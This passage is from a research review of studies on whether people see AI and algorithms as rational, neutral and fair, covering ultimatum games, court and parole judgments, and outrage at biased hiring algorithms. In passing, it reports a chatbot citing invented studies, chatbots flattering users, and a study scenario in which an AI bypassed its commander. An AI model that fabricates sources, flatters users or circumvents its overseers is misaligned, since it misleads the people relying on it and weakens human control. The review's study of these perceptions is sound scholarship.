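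The woman was comparing chatbots with her neighbours, so her preference is understandable even if chatbots are biased. A participant in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples who talked with the help of a chatbot, made a similar comparison with human mediators. The participant said that you worry a person might be biased, but that it is easier "if you know that the bot is impartial". Neither comparison shows that people think AI is free of bias in general. In *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, a study of deepfakes, all three US focus groups were at least partly aware of algorithmic bias.

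The law is a harder test, because judges are already supposed to be neutral. In June 2025, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues gave 488 Germans a story about a tenant and a landlord who both get legal advice from AI (*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 2026). When the two fail to agree, another AI system handles the case in court without a human judge. Respondents then described the risks and benefits in their own words.

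People mentioned neutrality as a benefit less often than practical help and savings of time and money. Their most common worry was that AI would make mistakes. They also rated three statements, that AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased, at an average of 2.92 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. Similar statements about the German legal system averaged 3.20. People who rated AI as fairer were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, but their opinion of the legal system had no detectable link to that view.

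Some respondents praised AI's neutrality. One valued its "incorruptibility", and another thought it could be fair because it takes more into account than a judge could. Others pointed out that AI depends on what people tell it. One called its neutral position an advantage but warned that someone could feed it fake information. Another had noticed that if you tell a chatbot something is wrong, "it often adopts this opinion", and thought this made it too easy to manipulate in a dispute.

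The praise and the doubt are compatible, because a landlord can't bribe an AI that has no stake in a case, but the AI may also have no reason to resist a landlord who keeps insisting that he is right. On this view, the danger comes from the people using the system. In the answers that Kieslich and colleagues quote when discussing neutrality, no one suggests that the AI might pursue an aim of its own.

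### Metaphors for AI

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___" and told them that accuracy didn't matter. They collected 11,790 valid answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, from samples that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 main metaphors. These were the six most common:

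| Metaphor | Share of answers | From one participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "It still needs input to have an accurate output" |
| Brain | 10% | "It also operates without emotions" |
| Search engine | 9% | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | "can be prone to making mistakes" |
| Robot | 8% | "processes information but has no feelings" |
| Computer | 7% | "a computer actively thinking" |

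Less common metaphors included a mirror (4%), a child (4%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%).

Readers can't tell whether someone thinks AI is objective just from the name of their metaphor, such as "tool" or "deity". The participant quoted under "tool" compared AI to a scientific calculator to make the point that its output depends on its input. One person who compared AI to a deity credited it with logical decisions, but said it lacks "the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair for most". This contradicts the idea that leaving out emotion makes a decision fair.

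Cheng and colleagues also scored how human-like each metaphor was. They blanked out "AI" in the sentence and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there. The score is

$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})},$$

where each $P$ is the probability the model gives that pronoun. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor gets a positive score and counts as human-like. But someone might call AI a teacher just because it supplies answers, without thinking it has feelings or motives.

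Other scores measured warmth and competence by comparing the meaning of each answer with lists of words people associate with those qualities. These scores are rough, especially for warmth. For example, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" were both scored as warm.

How often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they trusted it, followed by the warmth and competence of their metaphors. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and AI use together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. It is unclear whether the metaphors cause the trust, because people who already trust AI may choose more flattering comparisons.

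People who used human-like metaphors for AI tended to trust it slightly more, the opposite of what we would expect if people trusted AI mainly because it seemed unlike a person. These metaphors also became about a third more common during the study, as people used "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" more often and "computer" and "search engine" less often. People may therefore have been starting to see AI less as a calculating machine, though the data are now more than two years old.

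### Several theories in one person

The metaphor study collected only one answer from each participant, so it can't show whether people switch between theories, but longer interviews and surveys can. In the study by Hobbs and colleagues, one man described chatbots as logical but also as "pandering", and still valued them as somewhere to vent. Another respondent wanted a chatbot's objective view of a personal conflict but found it "too pro-me". The educator in Banks's interviews who called Copilot needy later complained that AI gives advice without knowing what a bad day feels like.

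Some of these combinations are consistent. A chatbot could treat gay and straight users alike and still flatter both, so the first man may have been right on both counts. Others depend on the situation. An AI looks like a faulty tool when it gets a hotel's location wrong, but like a cheat when it wins three coin tosses and asks for money. So someone who tells a pollster that AI is neutral might also call it a cheat without seeing a contradiction.

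The way people form their theories may help explain the mixture. In focus groups reported in *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), people formed theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing them with familiar objects. These sources can conflict, since "machine" suggests a calculator but a long conversation with a chatbot can feel like talking to someone. People who work in technology also have competing views. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which combines interviews with technology professionals and an analysis of public discourse, describes a debate over whether AI is conventional software or something closer to a humanlike coworker.

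It is hard to know how literally to take people's words. A driver may say that a car refuses to start without believing it has a will, and people may use "needy" or "rebellion" about AI in the same way. People may also treat AI differently from how they describe it. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of researchers who used AI in their work, found discrepancies between participants' descriptions and their chat logs.

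### Who took part

None of these studies can show what share of the public holds mixed theories. Open answers are a poor way to count beliefs, because people leave out much of what they think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), only 7% to 8% of users' written reflections described the AI as objective or unbiased, but other users may have thought so without mentioning it. Kieslich and colleagues found people's explanations of their risk judgments too varied to count, so they picked out themes and illustrative quotations.

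The interview samples were also unrepresentative. Of the 25 members of the public whom Jensen and colleagues interviewed, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree and none was over 60. Banks recruited through forums and social networks, which favours people who like talking about AI. She also analysed the interviews alone, and another analyst might have distinguished hallucination from deception differently.

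Banks tried to recruit people with varied political views, but conservatives were less likely to answer her screening survey or accept an interview. This is a particular problem for the subversion scenario, in which an AI bypassed its commander. Moral foundations theory, the psychological theory behind most of her scenarios, holds that conservatives tend to give more weight to authority than liberals do, so a more balanced sample might have judged the AI more harshly.

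## Experiments on whether people see AI as rational and fair

An experiment can keep a decision the same and change only who people think made it. If they judge the decision differently when they think an AI made it, their beliefs about AI probably explain the difference. These experiments suggest that most people see AI as rational, but count this in its favour only for some decisions and in some social settings.

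### Reason and feeling

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* reports three studies from University College Dublin on the belief that AI is logical. In the first, 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated how either an AI or a typical person makes decisions, on a scale from 1 ("feeling") to 9 ("reason"). AI scored 8.35 on average, near the top of the scale, and a typical person scored 4.33, slightly to the feeling side of the midpoint.

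Several effect sizes in the paper are wrong. The measure it uses, Cohen's $d$, is the distance between an average and a reference value, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the answers). For AI this gives

$$d=\frac{8.35-5}{0.86}\approx 3.9.$$

The paper mistakenly prints standard deviations as effect sizes, giving 0.855 for AI and 1.479 for the typical person. The correct effect size for the typical person is about 0.45. People hold a much firmer view about AI's reason than about human emotion, but the printed figures suggest the opposite.

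On a single scale, people also have to trade reason against feeling, although a decision can involve both. In the second study, 101 people therefore rated reason and feeling separately, for an AI and for a typical person. The researchers subtracted the reason score from the feeling score, so the result could range from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling). AI averaged −5.78 and a typical person +1.68.

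These scores don't necessarily mean that people think AI reasons well. Someone who believes that AI has no feelings has to choose a score closer to "reason" on the first scale, and might also give a pocket calculator a 9. Neither study measured whether people think AI is fair, so the studies are evidence about only two of the four beliefs, that AI is logical and that it has no emotions.

### An unfair offer

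The third Dublin study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. With only one round, players have no reason to build a reputation as tough bargainers, so a player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. But people often reject low offers, giving up money to avoid a deal they find unfair.

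The researchers told participants that the other player was either a person or a recently developed AI. Everyone received the same offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, and the other player would keep the rest. Of the 626 people in the analysis, 49.2% of those facing the "AI" accepted, compared with 37.5% of those facing the "human". The gap of 11.7 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as small as 4 points or as large as 20.

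The researchers explain the difference in acceptance by proposing that people who expect a rational opponent become more rational themselves. After choosing, participants rated how far the other player had relied on reason and on feeling, and these ratings could statistically account for the difference. But a participant who had just taken the 10 cents might have called the other player rational to justify taking it. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring people's beliefs a few days before they play.

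The belief was also much weaker in the game than in the questionnaires, which is easy to miss because the paper prints standard deviations as effect sizes there too. The last column divides each average's distance from the neutral point by its standard deviation:

| Study | Who participants rated | Printed $d$ | Recomputed $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | AI, toward reason | 0.855 | 3.9 |
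| First questionnaire | Person, toward feeling | 1.479 | 0.45 |
| Second questionnaire | AI, toward reason | 2.161 | 2.7 |
| Second questionnaire | Person, toward feeling | 2.42 | 0.7 |
| Ultimatum game | AI, toward reason | 4.521 | 0.28 |
| Ultimatum game | Person, toward feeling | 4.186 | 0.35 |

In the game, people rated a particular player that had just tried to keep 90% of the money, and they disagreed widely about it. The near-unanimous view of "typical" AI evidently doesn't fully extend to a particular AI that has just acted.

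The paper offers several rival explanations. People might act in the same calculating way toward a human whom the researchers described as highly intelligent or unemotional, in which case the effect isn't specific to AI. They might think an AI bears less moral responsibility for its offer, or not expect it to follow norms of fairness. Rejecting the offer could also be a reasoned attempt to enforce fairness, so treating acceptance as rational and rejection as emotional is risky. Finally, people may reject low offers both to punish hostile intentions and because they dislike unequal outcomes. An AI opponent might remove only the first motive, which would explain why half the participants still refused.

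The explanation about norms matters most for alignment, because people who don't expect fairness from a machine may tolerate treatment from it that they would punish in a person. The game is also unusual among these experiments because the AI's apparent interests conflicted with the participant's, so a participant could see the AI as both perfectly rational and self-interested.

The researchers suggest that in a game that rewards cooperation, the same belief could make people trust AI less. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Someone who expects an AI to maximise its own payoff would expect it to betray them. The Dublin studies didn't test this.

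### When the human might be biased

People may find an algorithm's supposed objectivity more attractive when they suspect the human alternative of prejudice. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, tested this in three online studies with 1,107 people in the United States, 528 of them women. In the first study, unemployed job seekers could win 50 cents if an evaluator rated their chance of finding work within six months higher than another participant's. They chose either an algorithm or a human research assistant as the evaluator. Among the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the assistant was a man, and 39% did when the assistant was a woman. Only 76 women took part in this study, so these percentages are rough.

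The second study asked people to imagine applying for their dream job. This time 46% of women preferred the algorithm to a man, and 25% preferred it to a woman. The researchers had planned for 500 participants, but many failed a comprehension check. Among the 119 women who remained, the difference (44% against 31%) was not statistically significant. The researchers then recruited 200 more people, and the difference became significant. Pethig and Kroenung disclose all this. The difference was also significant in the first batch when they kept people who had failed one of the two checks. Still, adding participants after seeing a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely.

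In the third study, about an internal promotion, participants rated on 11-point scales whether each evaluator's judgment would be "reasonable and logical", "rational and objective" and so on. Pethig and Kroenung subtracted the human's score from the algorithm's and called the result relative algorithmic objectivity. Women rated the algorithm 0.60 points above a male manager but 0.27 points below a female one. The difference between these two gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), as did the test of whether it explained women's preferences.

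Men showed nearly the same pattern. They rated the algorithm 0.35 points above a female manager and 0.34 points below a male one, which also fell just short of significance. If both results are real, men and women each seem to have expected more objectivity from managers of their own sex, so women's experience of discrimination can't be the whole explanation.

Most participants still wanted a human evaluator. In the second study, 33% of all participants chose the algorithm, and in the third, the average preference was 3.03 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. Many people seem to see an algorithm as a way to avoid a particular human rather than as their first choice. The LGBTQ+ woman who preferred a chatbot to her possibly prejudiced neighbours was also comparing it with particular people.

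That comparison can mislead if the algorithm is biased too. Pethig and Kroenung based the background questions in their first study on a set developed by Austria's public employment service. The service's algorithm predicted worse job prospects for women than for men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose such an algorithm to avoid a man's prejudice could get a lower score than a fair-minded man would have given her.

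Suspicion of humans may also help explain a mixed result about policing. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) gave 642 UK residents a story about a police officer who relied on either experience or an algorithm. The officer decided either to stop and search someone or to send more officers to a crime hotspot, and the story ended well or badly. For example, the search found either items that could be used in a crime or nothing.

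Overall, participants' fairness ratings did not differ significantly between decisions based on an algorithm and those based on an officer's judgment (p = 0.242), though participants trusted the algorithmic decisions less. Hobson and colleagues write in the abstract that people found the algorithm "less fair", but that was true only of the hotspot story. In the stop-and-search story, participants rated the algorithmic decision as slightly fairer. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about bias in stop and search and may therefore be more open to letting a machine decide. This is a guess, because they didn't ask participants about it.

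Participants rated a successful decision as less biased than an unsuccessful one, whether or not the officer had used an algorithm. But an officer who stops a man because of his race has made a biased decision even if he happens to find a crowbar. If people judge AI in the same way, they may wrongly see a system as impartial because it usually gets good results.

The study is weaker evidence about algorithms acting alone. A police officer carried out the decision in every version, and the fairness questions were about the officer, including whether the officer's decision-making was "impartial". Participants may have been judging a person who used an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself.

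### Tasks that seem to need feeling

People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the task. According to Pethig and Kroenung, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people resisted algorithms more for subjective tasks than for objective ones, meaning those that involve numbers or measurable facts. Estimating a delivery time would count as objective, and judging a poem as subjective. Hobson and colleagues report that Lee (2018) found a similar pattern in management. People thought an algorithm was as fair as a human at mechanical work such as scheduling shifts, but less fair at tasks that seemed to need human judgment.

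Hiring has elements of both, which may be why Pew's respondents expected AI to treat applicants consistently but not to recognise unusual potential. Judging a court case also has elements of both. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 1,822 Americans in two experiments to imagine an amicable divorce handled by either a human judge or an AI. Participants rated the judge from 1 to 9 for fairness, lack of bias, trustworthiness and predictability, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into a trust score.

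In the larger experiment, participants trusted human judges more than AI judges, with scores of 6.58 and 5.65. They expected the AI to be faster and cheaper, but were much less willing to submit their case to it. Their willingness averaged 5.36 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.30 for a human judge. Some versions of the case included technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and others included emotional ones, such as a partner's mental health problems. Trust in the AI fell further in the emotional cases but not in the technical ones. This extra drop was small but appeared in both experiments.

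The trust score combines four ratings, so it can't show whether people thought the AI was more biased than a human. The AI's average score was above the midpoint of the scale, so people trusted it somewhat, but less than they trusted a human. The finding may not hold everywhere. Yalcin and colleagues cite work by Helberger and colleagues in which people sometimes considered automated decision-makers fairer than human ones, and they suspect that AI judges would do better in countries where people distrust the courts.

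The resistance is stronger when lives or freedom are at stake. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran nine studies with people in the United States and Canada. In one, participants rated how acceptable it was for a government computer or a committee of experts and community representatives to decide which prisoners to release on parole. The computer scored 1.80 out of 5, and the committee scored 3.42.

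Participants also rated the minds of the computer and the committee. Out of 5, the computer scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Both differences partly accounted, statistically, for why participants found the computer less acceptable. This suggests that people are less willing to let a machine decide because it lacks feeling, even though that lack is supposed to make it fair. The result agrees with the survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which most Americans thought an AI would need subjective experience to be a fair judge. However, the parole description mentioned the prisoner's remorse and the "emotional testimony of the victims", which may have made feeling seem especially relevant.

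People seem to object to machines making decisions even when the decisions turn out well, so expecting worse decisions is probably not their only reason. Bigman and Gray tested this with a story about an injured child who faces paralysis unless someone approves a risky operation. Even when the operation succeeded, participants found it less acceptable for a computer to have made the decision (2.71) than for a doctor (3.43).

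The researchers then tried to reduce the aversion. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions raised its experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95 but hardly changed how acceptable people found it. Limiting the computer to advice worked better. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 4 wanted the computer alone.

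People also seem willing to set aside their objection when the computer performs clearly better, provided they can compare it directly with the doctor. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it. But when each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer, a higher success rate made no significant difference to the ratings.

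Bigman and Gray studied only moral decisions, so they can't say whether the aversion is specific to morality. The studies also predate ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots every day might answer differently. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally want an emotionless machine in charge because it will be fair. They are more consistent with people wanting the machine's calculations but leaving the decision to someone else.

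### Verdicts people already agree with

If people treated AI as a neutral adviser, they would give its findings the same weight whichever political side the findings helped. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested this in three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about a reliable AI that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank managers. In one story, it found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples, which liberals would tend to see as evidence of wrongdoing. In another, it flagged a judge who ruled against polluting companies far more often than average, which conservatives would be more likely to object to.

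People were more willing to act on findings that suited their politics. In the first experiment, participants who were one standard deviation further to the right politically were about 0.16 standard deviations less willing to investigate when the finding suited liberals, and about 0.15 more willing when it suited conservatives. These effects were modest, but they remained after Liu and Moore controlled for participants' general attitudes toward AI. In the third experiment, they measured views on LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection directly, and found the same pattern when they asked about suspending the person during an investigation.

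The results for trust and fairness were less consistent. Agreement with the AI's finding had no clear effect on either in the first experiment but raised both in the second. In the third, it raised perceived fairness on both issues, but trust only on LGBTQ+ rights. Participants' general attitudes toward AI mattered at least as much as agreement for these judgments in that experiment. People therefore seem to start with a fairly stable opinion of AI and adjust it somewhat depending on whether they like its finding.

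Liu and Moore expected conservatives to show a stronger tendency than liberals to favour findings they agreed with, but the first two experiments found the opposite. That comparison is shaky because the samples leaned left, with only about a fifth of participants right of centre.

Some of the effect may also have an innocent explanation. An environmentalist might accept the AI's statistics about the judge and still see no reason to investigate, since the companies may really have broken the law. People can refuse to act on a finding without thinking the AI is biased, and Liu and Moore note that favouring information that fits one's beliefs can be rational. They didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so the experiments can't show whether people are more or less partisan about advice from an AI than about the same advice from a person.

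Opinions about AI may affect how people judge its reasoning. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked students at a Chinese university to rate the logic of two short texts about children's critical thinking. A chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu wrote one text, and a student wrote the other. The AI text was clearly organised but cited invented studies, while the student's was livelier but argued poorly. The researchers didn't tell participants which was which, but about nine in ten of the 129 students in the first part of the study guessed correctly.

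In that part, 54% of students rated the human text as more logical and about a quarter preferred the AI text. This is a useful check on the Dublin questionnaires, because people can believe that AI is rational and still find its arguments weak. A 30-minute lesson on logical argument didn't change the rating of the AI text. Students who had the lesson rated the human text lower than those who hadn't (3.78 out of 5 compared with 4.20), apparently because they noticed more of its faults. But the researchers assigned the lesson to whole classes, not to randomly chosen students, so the classes may have differed anyway.

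In the second part, students rated the texts and answered questions about AI writing in general. Their opinion of AI's logic was the strongest predictor of which text they preferred. Cun and colleagues conclude that students who thought AI was logical judged its text more favourably. The written comments from the first part support this, but the column labels in one table imply the opposite, probably by mistake. Judging the AI text could also have influenced students' opinions of AI writing, since they did both in the same session.

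Students on both sides overlooked faults in the text they preferred. Those who favoured the human text often mistook its smooth style for logic. Those who favoured the AI text praised its evidence, including the studies the chatbot had made up.

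## Experiments on reactions to biased algorithms

A machine-learning tool that Amazon developed to screen job applications discriminated against women. It marked down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the tool and said it had never used it. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* quotes a researcher, Morewedge, who attributes the tool's bias to managers' biased hiring in the past. Women made up 39% of Amazon's workforce at the time, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because that share also depends on how many women applied.

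The tool caused public anger, but Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, suspected that a human recruiter who did the same would have caused more. They reasoned that people are less likely to suppose that a program dislikes women, and thought this would outweigh two reasons to expect more anger at an algorithm. One algorithm can reject far more people than one recruiter can, and unusual wrongs tend to provoke stronger reactions than familiar ones. The researchers called the predicted difference the algorithmic outrage deficit and ran eight studies to look for it.

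### The same discrimination by an algorithm and by a person

In the first study, 230 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that hired almost no women as engineers even though many applied. An audit traced the problem to the first round of screening, where women systematically received lower star ratings than men. Some participants read that a self-learning algorithm assigned the ratings, and others read that a human resources specialist did.

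On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the algorithm at 80 for having discriminated and the specialist at 89. They rated the algorithm as more objective than the specialist (51 versus 25) and less prejudiced (54 versus 72).

The objectivity scores are easy to overstate. Participants rated whether the algorithm was "data-driven", relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions, and an algorithm is data-driven almost by definition. Participants who had just read about a sexist algorithm also gave it a score of only 51, the middle of the scale, though they rated the specialist much lower.

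In the next study, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage by giving 770 people nearly the same story and asking how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. They asked about the actions because being angry with an algorithm might seem odd. Outrage averaged 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = .098) with the 240 people the researchers had originally planned for, so they registered a plan to recruit about 560 more. Pethig and Kroenung also recruited more people, which made their result less certain, but here it hardly matters. If the two versions of the story provoked equal outrage, a gap as large as the final one would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments.

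### Does perceived prejudice explain the gap?

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged because they see less prejudice in an algorithm. They tested this with mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through a third variable, here perceived prejudice, and the part that doesn't.

The calculation has two steps. The researchers coded the algorithm as 1 and the human as −1, so each effect is half the difference between the two groups. Reading about the algorithm lowered perceived prejudice by 7.65 points on this coding. Among people who had read the same version, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through prejudice, about −6.5 points, or −6.55 before rounding. The rest of the effect is close to zero:

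$$\underbrace{-6.15}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{-6.55}_{\text{through perceived prejudice}}+\underbrace{0.40}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Doubling the total gives the gap of 12.3 points between the groups. So, statistically, lower perceived prejudice accounts for the whole gap.

The evidence that perceived prejudice explains the effect is weaker than it looks, because Bigman and colleagues randomly assigned who read about the algorithm but couldn't randomly assign who saw prejudice in it. People who are already furious may agree that the culprit "is sexist" because of their anger, and people who care a lot about sexism may give high ratings for both prejudice and anger. When the researchers added perceived intention to the analysis, it also accounted for part of the effect, though a smaller part than prejudice did.

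A better test is to change how prejudiced the algorithm seems and see whether outrage changes too. Bigman and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, and only one worked.

In the successful attempt, 783 people from the United States and Canada imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. Some read that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known for hostility to women. Others read that it came from a company that was run by women and paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 for the hostile company's algorithm and 4.96 for the egalitarian company's. It averaged 5.52 when participants read nothing about the programmers and 5.85 when a human recruiter had discriminated. Outrage therefore depended more on who had written the algorithm than on whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated. However, participants may have been angry at the hostile company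 itself and carried that anger over to its algorithm.

The difference between the human and the algorithm with unknown programmers also became significant only after the researchers doubled the sample (p = .115 among the first 480 people, p = .006 in the full sample). This evidence is respectable, but not overwhelming like the evidence from the AeonTech story.

In the unsuccessful attempt, 737 Americans read one of two descriptions of the same biased algorithm. One compared it to a human being with tastes, opinions and feelings about applicants, and the other to a supercomputer that extracts useful features from data. Perceived prejudice was 60 among those who read the humanlike description and 46 among the others, but outrage was 52 in both groups.

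Bigman and colleagues suggest that a second effect cancels out the first, because people also trust humanlike machines more and forgive them more easily. Their analysis shows two effects of almost equal size in opposite directions, but they didn't measure trust or forgiveness in this study. The experiment does show that making an algorithm seem more prejudiced isn't always enough to make people angrier at it.

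### How large and how general the deficit is

The outrage deficit itself is on firmer ground than the explanation for it. It appeared in every direct comparison of outrage at the discriminatory act, including five replications in which the algorithm or person made the hiring decision instead of only screening applicants. The last column gives the size of the gap in standard deviations:

| Experiment | People who took part | Discrimination by | Gap (d) |
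|---|---|---|---|
| AeonTech story, US | 804 | Sex | 0.42 |
| Replication | 122 | Race | 0.80 |
| Replication | 240 | Race | 0.39 |
| Replication | 241 | Sex | 0.46 |
| Replication | 241 | Age | 0.34 |
| Replication, UK | 1,503 | Sex | 0.26 |
| Technology workers, Norway | 206 | Sex | 0.34 |
| Amazon story, US and Canada | 964 | Sex | 0.28 |

The smallest sample produced the largest gap. The UK sample is probably the best guide to the general public, because it was by far the largest and the researchers chose it to be roughly representative. Its gap was small, at 0.26. If outrage follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a human would be angrier than a randomly chosen person who read about an algorithm about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

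In the UK, the reduction was clear among men but smaller and just short of significance among women (p = .052). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that people in the affected group react differently. None of the eight studies tested people who had lost a job to a biased algorithm.

The Norwegian study tested whether the outrage deficit comes from ignorance about AI. Employees of five companies that supply technology to banks were asked to imagine that either their own employer's hiring system or a man called Mr Davie had penalised the word "women's" on résumés. Among the 155 who passed an attention check, outrage was 6.16 out of 7 for the system and 6.60 for Mr Davie.

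People who said they knew more about AI than the average Norwegian showed a larger deficit, while those who said they knew less showed none. This counts against the hope that technical education will make people angrier about biased software. Someone who knows that a system copied its bias from old records has good reason not to think it hates women, and Bigman and colleagues don't claim that the deficit is irrational. But the study was small and the workers rated their own knowledge, so it doesn't show how real expertise affects the deficit.

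The Norwegians were less angry at the system, but this didn't clearly change what they wanted the company to do. They were about equally likely to say it should apologise, carry out an audit and try to hire more women.

### What the company gains by using an algorithm

If biased algorithms outrage people less than biased humans do, a company might avoid some criticism by letting an algorithm make its decisions. Bigman and colleagues tested this in three studies, with mixed results.

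One study measured outrage at AeonTech before and after participants learned about the discrimination. Participants were already somewhat outraged when they heard only that the company used an algorithm to screen applicants, rating their outrage at 24 out of 100, compared with 11 when it used a specialist. Afterward, the ratings rose to 64.5 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist, and the difference between the two was not significant.

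Bigman and colleagues emphasise that outrage rose less at the company with the algorithm (41 points) than at the one with the biased specialist (49 points), which is consistent with an outrage deficit. But the company with the algorithm still faced at least as much anger in the end, so using an algorithm did not protect it. The two measurements may also mean different things, since the first could only reflect dislike of automated hiring.

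In another study, participants judged two companies side by side, one with an algorithm and one with a specialist. They judged the company with the algorithm a little less harshly when both hired unusually few women (54 against 60), and praised it less when both hired unusually many (42 against 51).

The researchers describe the second case as a company that promotes gender equality, but in the story, the algorithm or specialist systematically rated women more positively than men. Some participants may have considered that discrimination too. This could be why they judged the company that used the algorithm more negatively as well as less positively, which the researchers hadn't expected.

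The last study, on legal liability, recruited only men because the researchers wanted people from outside the group that suffered the discrimination. The 225 men in the analysis read that female applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. They scored the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a specialist had.

This 18-point gap is larger than the gap in outrage, but the participants had also read that the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent. Someone who thinks software can't intend anything would be following the law by finding the company less liable, so the result reflects the legal test as much as the jurors' attitudes. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) note in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* that most real cases of algorithmic discrimination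 would fail the American test for this kind of claim because it requires intent. Many could still count as direct discrimination in the European Union, where courts look at the grounds for a decision.

### Equal treatment as a reason to see no bias

Bonezzi and Ostinelli propose a different explanation in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021). They found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that produced a gender or racial disparity if an algorithm had made it. Their participants believed that algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone, which would make an unequal result less likely to be a sign of bias.

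Bigman and colleagues' explanation concerns beliefs about an algorithm's motives, so a person can accept that the algorithm discriminated and still be less angry about it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's concerns the belief that algorithms are neutral, which can stop a person from seeing discrimination at all. Someone who holds that belief could look at the shortlist from the career-gap rule and conclude that the men were better applicants.

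Bonezzi and Ostinelli report that seeing less bias in algorithms made people more likely to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. The same pattern appeared among members of stigmatised groups. If it is widespread, it is more worrying than the outrage deficit, because someone who is only mildly angry about bias may still support an investigation, which someone who sees no bias has no reason to do.

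The effect on stereotypes may depend on whether people already know what caused a disparity. In the study that measured outrage at AeonTech twice, Bigman and colleagues asked whether men are statistically better at maths than women. Agreement was 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a specialist had rated the women lower. The researchers had told participants explicitly that the company hired almost no women because of the ratings, so participants had less need to explain the disparity by supposing that women were worse at the job.

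People may also accept an unfavourable decision more readily from a machine than from a person. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 people, on decisions such as how a company settles a dispute between employees. When the decision was unfavourable, participants considered AI fairer than a human decision-maker and reacted less negatively, partly because AI seemed unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers reminded people that AI can be biased.

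### When people judge the algorithm more harshly

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this experiment, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, five men and five women, one at a time. Participants saw a prediction of whether each applicant would repay the loan, then learned the actual outcome. All participants saw the same predictions, but some believed they came from a credit analyst and others believed they came from a statistical model.

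Both versions got four of the ten predictions wrong. In the unbiased version, the errors affected two men and two women who had repaid their loans. In the biased version, all four affected women.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst by about a third of a standard deviation, and they were less willing to have their own bank use it. Before the first error, they rated the two about equally. After an error in the biased version, their opinion of the model fell further than their opinion of the analyst. After an error in the unbiased version, the difference wasn't significant. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that bias, rather than error in general, caused the extra drop. Still, if people excused bias in machines, we would expect the opposite. In the written comments, one person called the biased model "pretty sexist", while two people who had seen the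 biased analyst called the analyst fair.

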